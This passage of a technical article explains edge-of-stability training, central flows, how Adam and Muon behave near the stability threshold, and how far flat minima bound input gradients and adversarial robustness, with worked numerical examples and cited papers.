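| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 117 |

With many weights, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On a quadratic loss, the component of the weights along each eigenvector evolves separately, so a single eigenvalue above 2/τ, where τ is the step size, makes gradient descent diverge. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) gives an example with curvatures 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.09, but with 0.11 it diverges along the steeper direction while still converging along the other.

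At this threshold, the loss also stops being a Lyapunov function for the discrete steps. If the curvature along a step never exceeds M, the loss falls by at least τ(1 − τM/2)‖∇ℒ‖², which is positive only when M < 2/τ. Non-expansive residual layers have the same step-size limit because they are also Euler steps down a potential.

The limit affects which minimum gradient descent can settle in. Consider a network with two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x, and the squared loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² for one training example with input 1 and label 1. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, and the largest curvature at that minimum is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first minimum but not at the second, although both give the same function.

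### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that successful training usually doesn't stay below the threshold. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples, and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The sharpness tended to rise as long as it was below 2/τ, where τ is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time. About 215 steps later, the loss jumped. On a quadratic loss the swings would have kept growing, but here the loss started falling again, with many short rises along the way, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues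 call this regime the edge of stability.

The step size seems to limit the sharpness. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300.

Avoiding the edge of stability would make training very slow. When a VGG network, a standard image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-10 with an approximation of gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009, and so at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps.

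The same pattern appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a small transformer. The sharpness rose less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, it usually dropped late in training, as the margins grew. The exact threshold applies only to full-batch training. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch, larger steps and smaller batches lead to lower sharpness, but it doesn't settle at a predictable value.

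### Why the weights do not diverge

The swings can stop growing if they lower the curvature, as they do for the loss ℒ(x, y) = ½yx², where y is the curvature in the x direction. Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 0.1 and y = 21 with a step size of 0.1. If y were fixed, x would change sign and grow in magnitude by 10% at every step. But the derivative with respect to y is ½x², so each step also lowers y by 0.05x². The swings grow to about 1.5 in 35 steps, by which time y has fallen below 20, the stability threshold for this step size. They then die out, and y ends near 18.9. The loss rises from about 0.1 to 22 before falling to zero.

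Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, apply this mechanism to general networks, building on earlier work by Damian and colleagues. Suppose that the weights swing around an average position w̄ along the steepest direction u, with displacement x. If S is the sharpness, the gradient is approximately

∇ℒ(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇ℒ(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

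The middle term changes sign with x and averages out. Because x² is never negative, the last term doesn't average out, and the swings push the weights towards lower sharpness on average. A second-order approximation of the loss, which the 2/τ rule is based on, omits this term.

The averaged path, which Cohen and colleagues call the central flow, follows

dw/dt = −τ(∇ℒ + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x² and one unit of time is one step. When the sharpness has reached 2/τ and would otherwise keep rising, only one value of σ² holds it there:

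σ² = −2⟨∇S, ∇ℒ⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

With this value, the central flow removes the part of the loss gradient that would raise the sharpness and descends along the rest. The loss therefore never rises along it, so the loss is again a Lyapunov function, but for the averaged path instead of the actual one. The actual loss is higher by about σ²/τ on average, which is 0.01 for τ = 0.01 and typical swings of σ = 0.01.

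The derivation of the central flow is informal, but the flow closely predicted the weights and the smoothed loss for several kinds of network, including when more than one direction was at the threshold. It became less accurate at large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. Rigorous results cover simpler cases. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and proves why the final sharpness is close to 2/τ.

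### Adam and Muon

Practitioners rarely use plain gradient descent. Adam and RMSProp rescale the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, so the threshold applies to the rescaled curvature. Cohen, Damian and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum (a running average of past gradients). They used this flow to show that the swings move RMSProp towards regions where it can take larger steps.

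Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, updates each weight matrix as a whole by taking the gradient or its running average and setting all nonzero singular values to approximately 1. The size of its step therefore doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. For a single weight, Muon without momentum moves downhill by the step size τ. On a quadratic loss, it ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum, but it doesn't diverge, however large the curvature.

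Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights, mostly without momentum. They estimated a "generalized sharpness", which is the curvature divided by the size of the gradient. In a model with 130 million weights, the estimate approached 2/τ at all four learning rates tested. The expected change in loss from a single Muon step was close to zero, but the loss kept falling over longer spans.

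However, the median cosine between successive steps was between −0.05 and −0.03, and +0.71 with momentum, whereas steps at the threshold of a one-dimensional quadratic reverse each other and have a cosine of −1. When Chen and colleagues doubled the learning rate partway through training, the loss rose at first but ended lower than without the change. They cite Kalra and colleagues, who found similar edge-of-stability behaviour with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in language models with up to 7 billion weights.

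Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, found instead that Muon ran well above the threshold used for Adam without diverging when training a small tanh network on full batches of CIFAR-10 images. The two results are compatible because the papers measure sharpness differently. Čović and colleagues rescale the curvature by the factors that turn the momentum into Muon's step, so a direction in which the momentum is very small can count very heavily. They suspect that Muon's steps are poorly aligned with the directions of highest rescaled curvature, but did not test this.

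A generalized sharpness of 2/τ does not imply that the minimum is flat. If a single weight with curvature a alternates between τ/2 and −τ/2 around the minimum, its gradient has size aτ/2, and dividing a by this gives 2/τ for every a. The generalized sharpness therefore depends on the size of the jumps, and a can be arbitrarily large.

### From flat weights to input gradients

For plain gradient descent and SGD, the step size limits the curvature of the minima where the weights can settle. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying (2021) connect this limit to the network's sensitivity to its input. For networks with a single output f, they use the fact that the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁.

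Let g be the gradient of f with respect to W₁x. The chain rule then gives two gradients:

∇f with respect to W₁ = gxᵀ, with norm ‖g‖‖x‖

∇f with respect to x = W₁ᵀg, with norm at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖

The input gradient is therefore at most ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ times as large as the weight gradient. Now suppose that the network fits all n training examples exactly under the squared loss. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, its trace, is then the average squared norm of the weight gradients. It follows that

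average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min ‖x‖²) × trace of the Hessian

where the average and the minimum are over the training inputs. A flat minimum, one with a small trace, therefore has small input gradients on average.

If the label in the two-weight network were 12 instead of 1, every minimum would satisfy w₁w₂ = 12 and have a curvature of at least 24. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 could not settle at any of these minima. More generally, at this step size it cannot settle on a function with a slope of 10 or more for this network.

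The inequality is less useful if W₁ is large. At (10, 0.1), its upper bound on the input gradient is about 100, although the true gradient is 1. Ma and Ying reply that training tends to keep the layers balanced. Under gradient flow on the two-weight network, for instance, w₁² − w₂² stays constant. In their Fashion MNIST network, the norm of W₁ grew only from 1.03 to 2.27 in 50,000 steps. They also found that weight gradients and input gradients were strongly correlated in this network and in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Larger steps and smaller batches made both gradients smaller.

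### How much robustness this provides

The bound from the step size alone is very loose for a large network. For weights that are stable under SGD, Ma and Ying's theorem limits the trace of the Hessian to 2/τ times the number of weights, which is 20 million for a million weights and τ = 0.1. With 60,000 training images the limit falls to 1.2 million, because the Hessian has at most one nonzero eigenvalue per image. If ‖W₁‖ = 2.27 and the images have length 10, the root-mean-square input gradient could still be about 250. If the labels are 1 and −1, the output must change by 1 to reach the decision boundary, and at that slope an input change of 0.004 is enough. The actual trace may be far smaller, but stable training doesn't guarantee it.

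An average can also hide sensitive images. If the average squared gradient over 60,000 images is 1, a single image may have a gradient of up to 245.

More importantly, the inequality concerns infinitesimal changes at training inputs. As the cubic equation showed, a function can be much steeper on the way to the boundary than at the input itself. Ma and Ying extend their bounds to balls around the training inputs by treating an input change Δx as a weight change:

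W₁(x + Δx) = (W₁ + W₁Δx xᵀ/‖x‖²)x

With the numbers above, an input change of norm 0.5 corresponds to a weight change of norm at most about 0.11. The extension assumes that the weight gradients grow by at most some factor C within that distance. The theorem gives no value for C, so it does not certify a radius. It also covers a new image only if that image is close enough to a training image.

The argument does not carry over to the losses that most classifiers use. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) points out that logistic loss approaches zero only as the weights grow to infinity, where solutions are arbitrarily flat even if they fit wrong labels. For a single weight w with loss ln(1 + e^(−w)), raising w from 1 to 10 lowers the curvature from 0.20 to 0.00005 because the classifier becomes more confident. If the score is wx,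 the decision boundary stays at x = 0, but the score's gradient with respect to x rises from 1 to 10.

Flatness is also hard to compare between optimizers. Using a sharpness measure that accounts for rescaled weights, Čović and colleagues found that flatter solutions had a smaller gap between training and validation accuracy, but only among runs with the same optimizer and a fixed learning rate. Muon's solutions were flatter than SGD's in these runs, but their gap was not correspondingly smaller.

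Networks trained in the ordinary way remain easy to attack. In a 2026 comparison by Brau and colleagues, a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.07 eliminated the whole margin of one such network, a ResNet. The comparison did not measure the flatness of the minimum, so it shows only that successful training doesn't by itself make a network robust.

A flat minimum does not necessarily prevent such failures. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that adversarial examples lie in flat regions where the network's predictions are confident. The paper argues that flatness is more useful for fine-tuning, which changes the weights directly and tends to leave them in the same basin.
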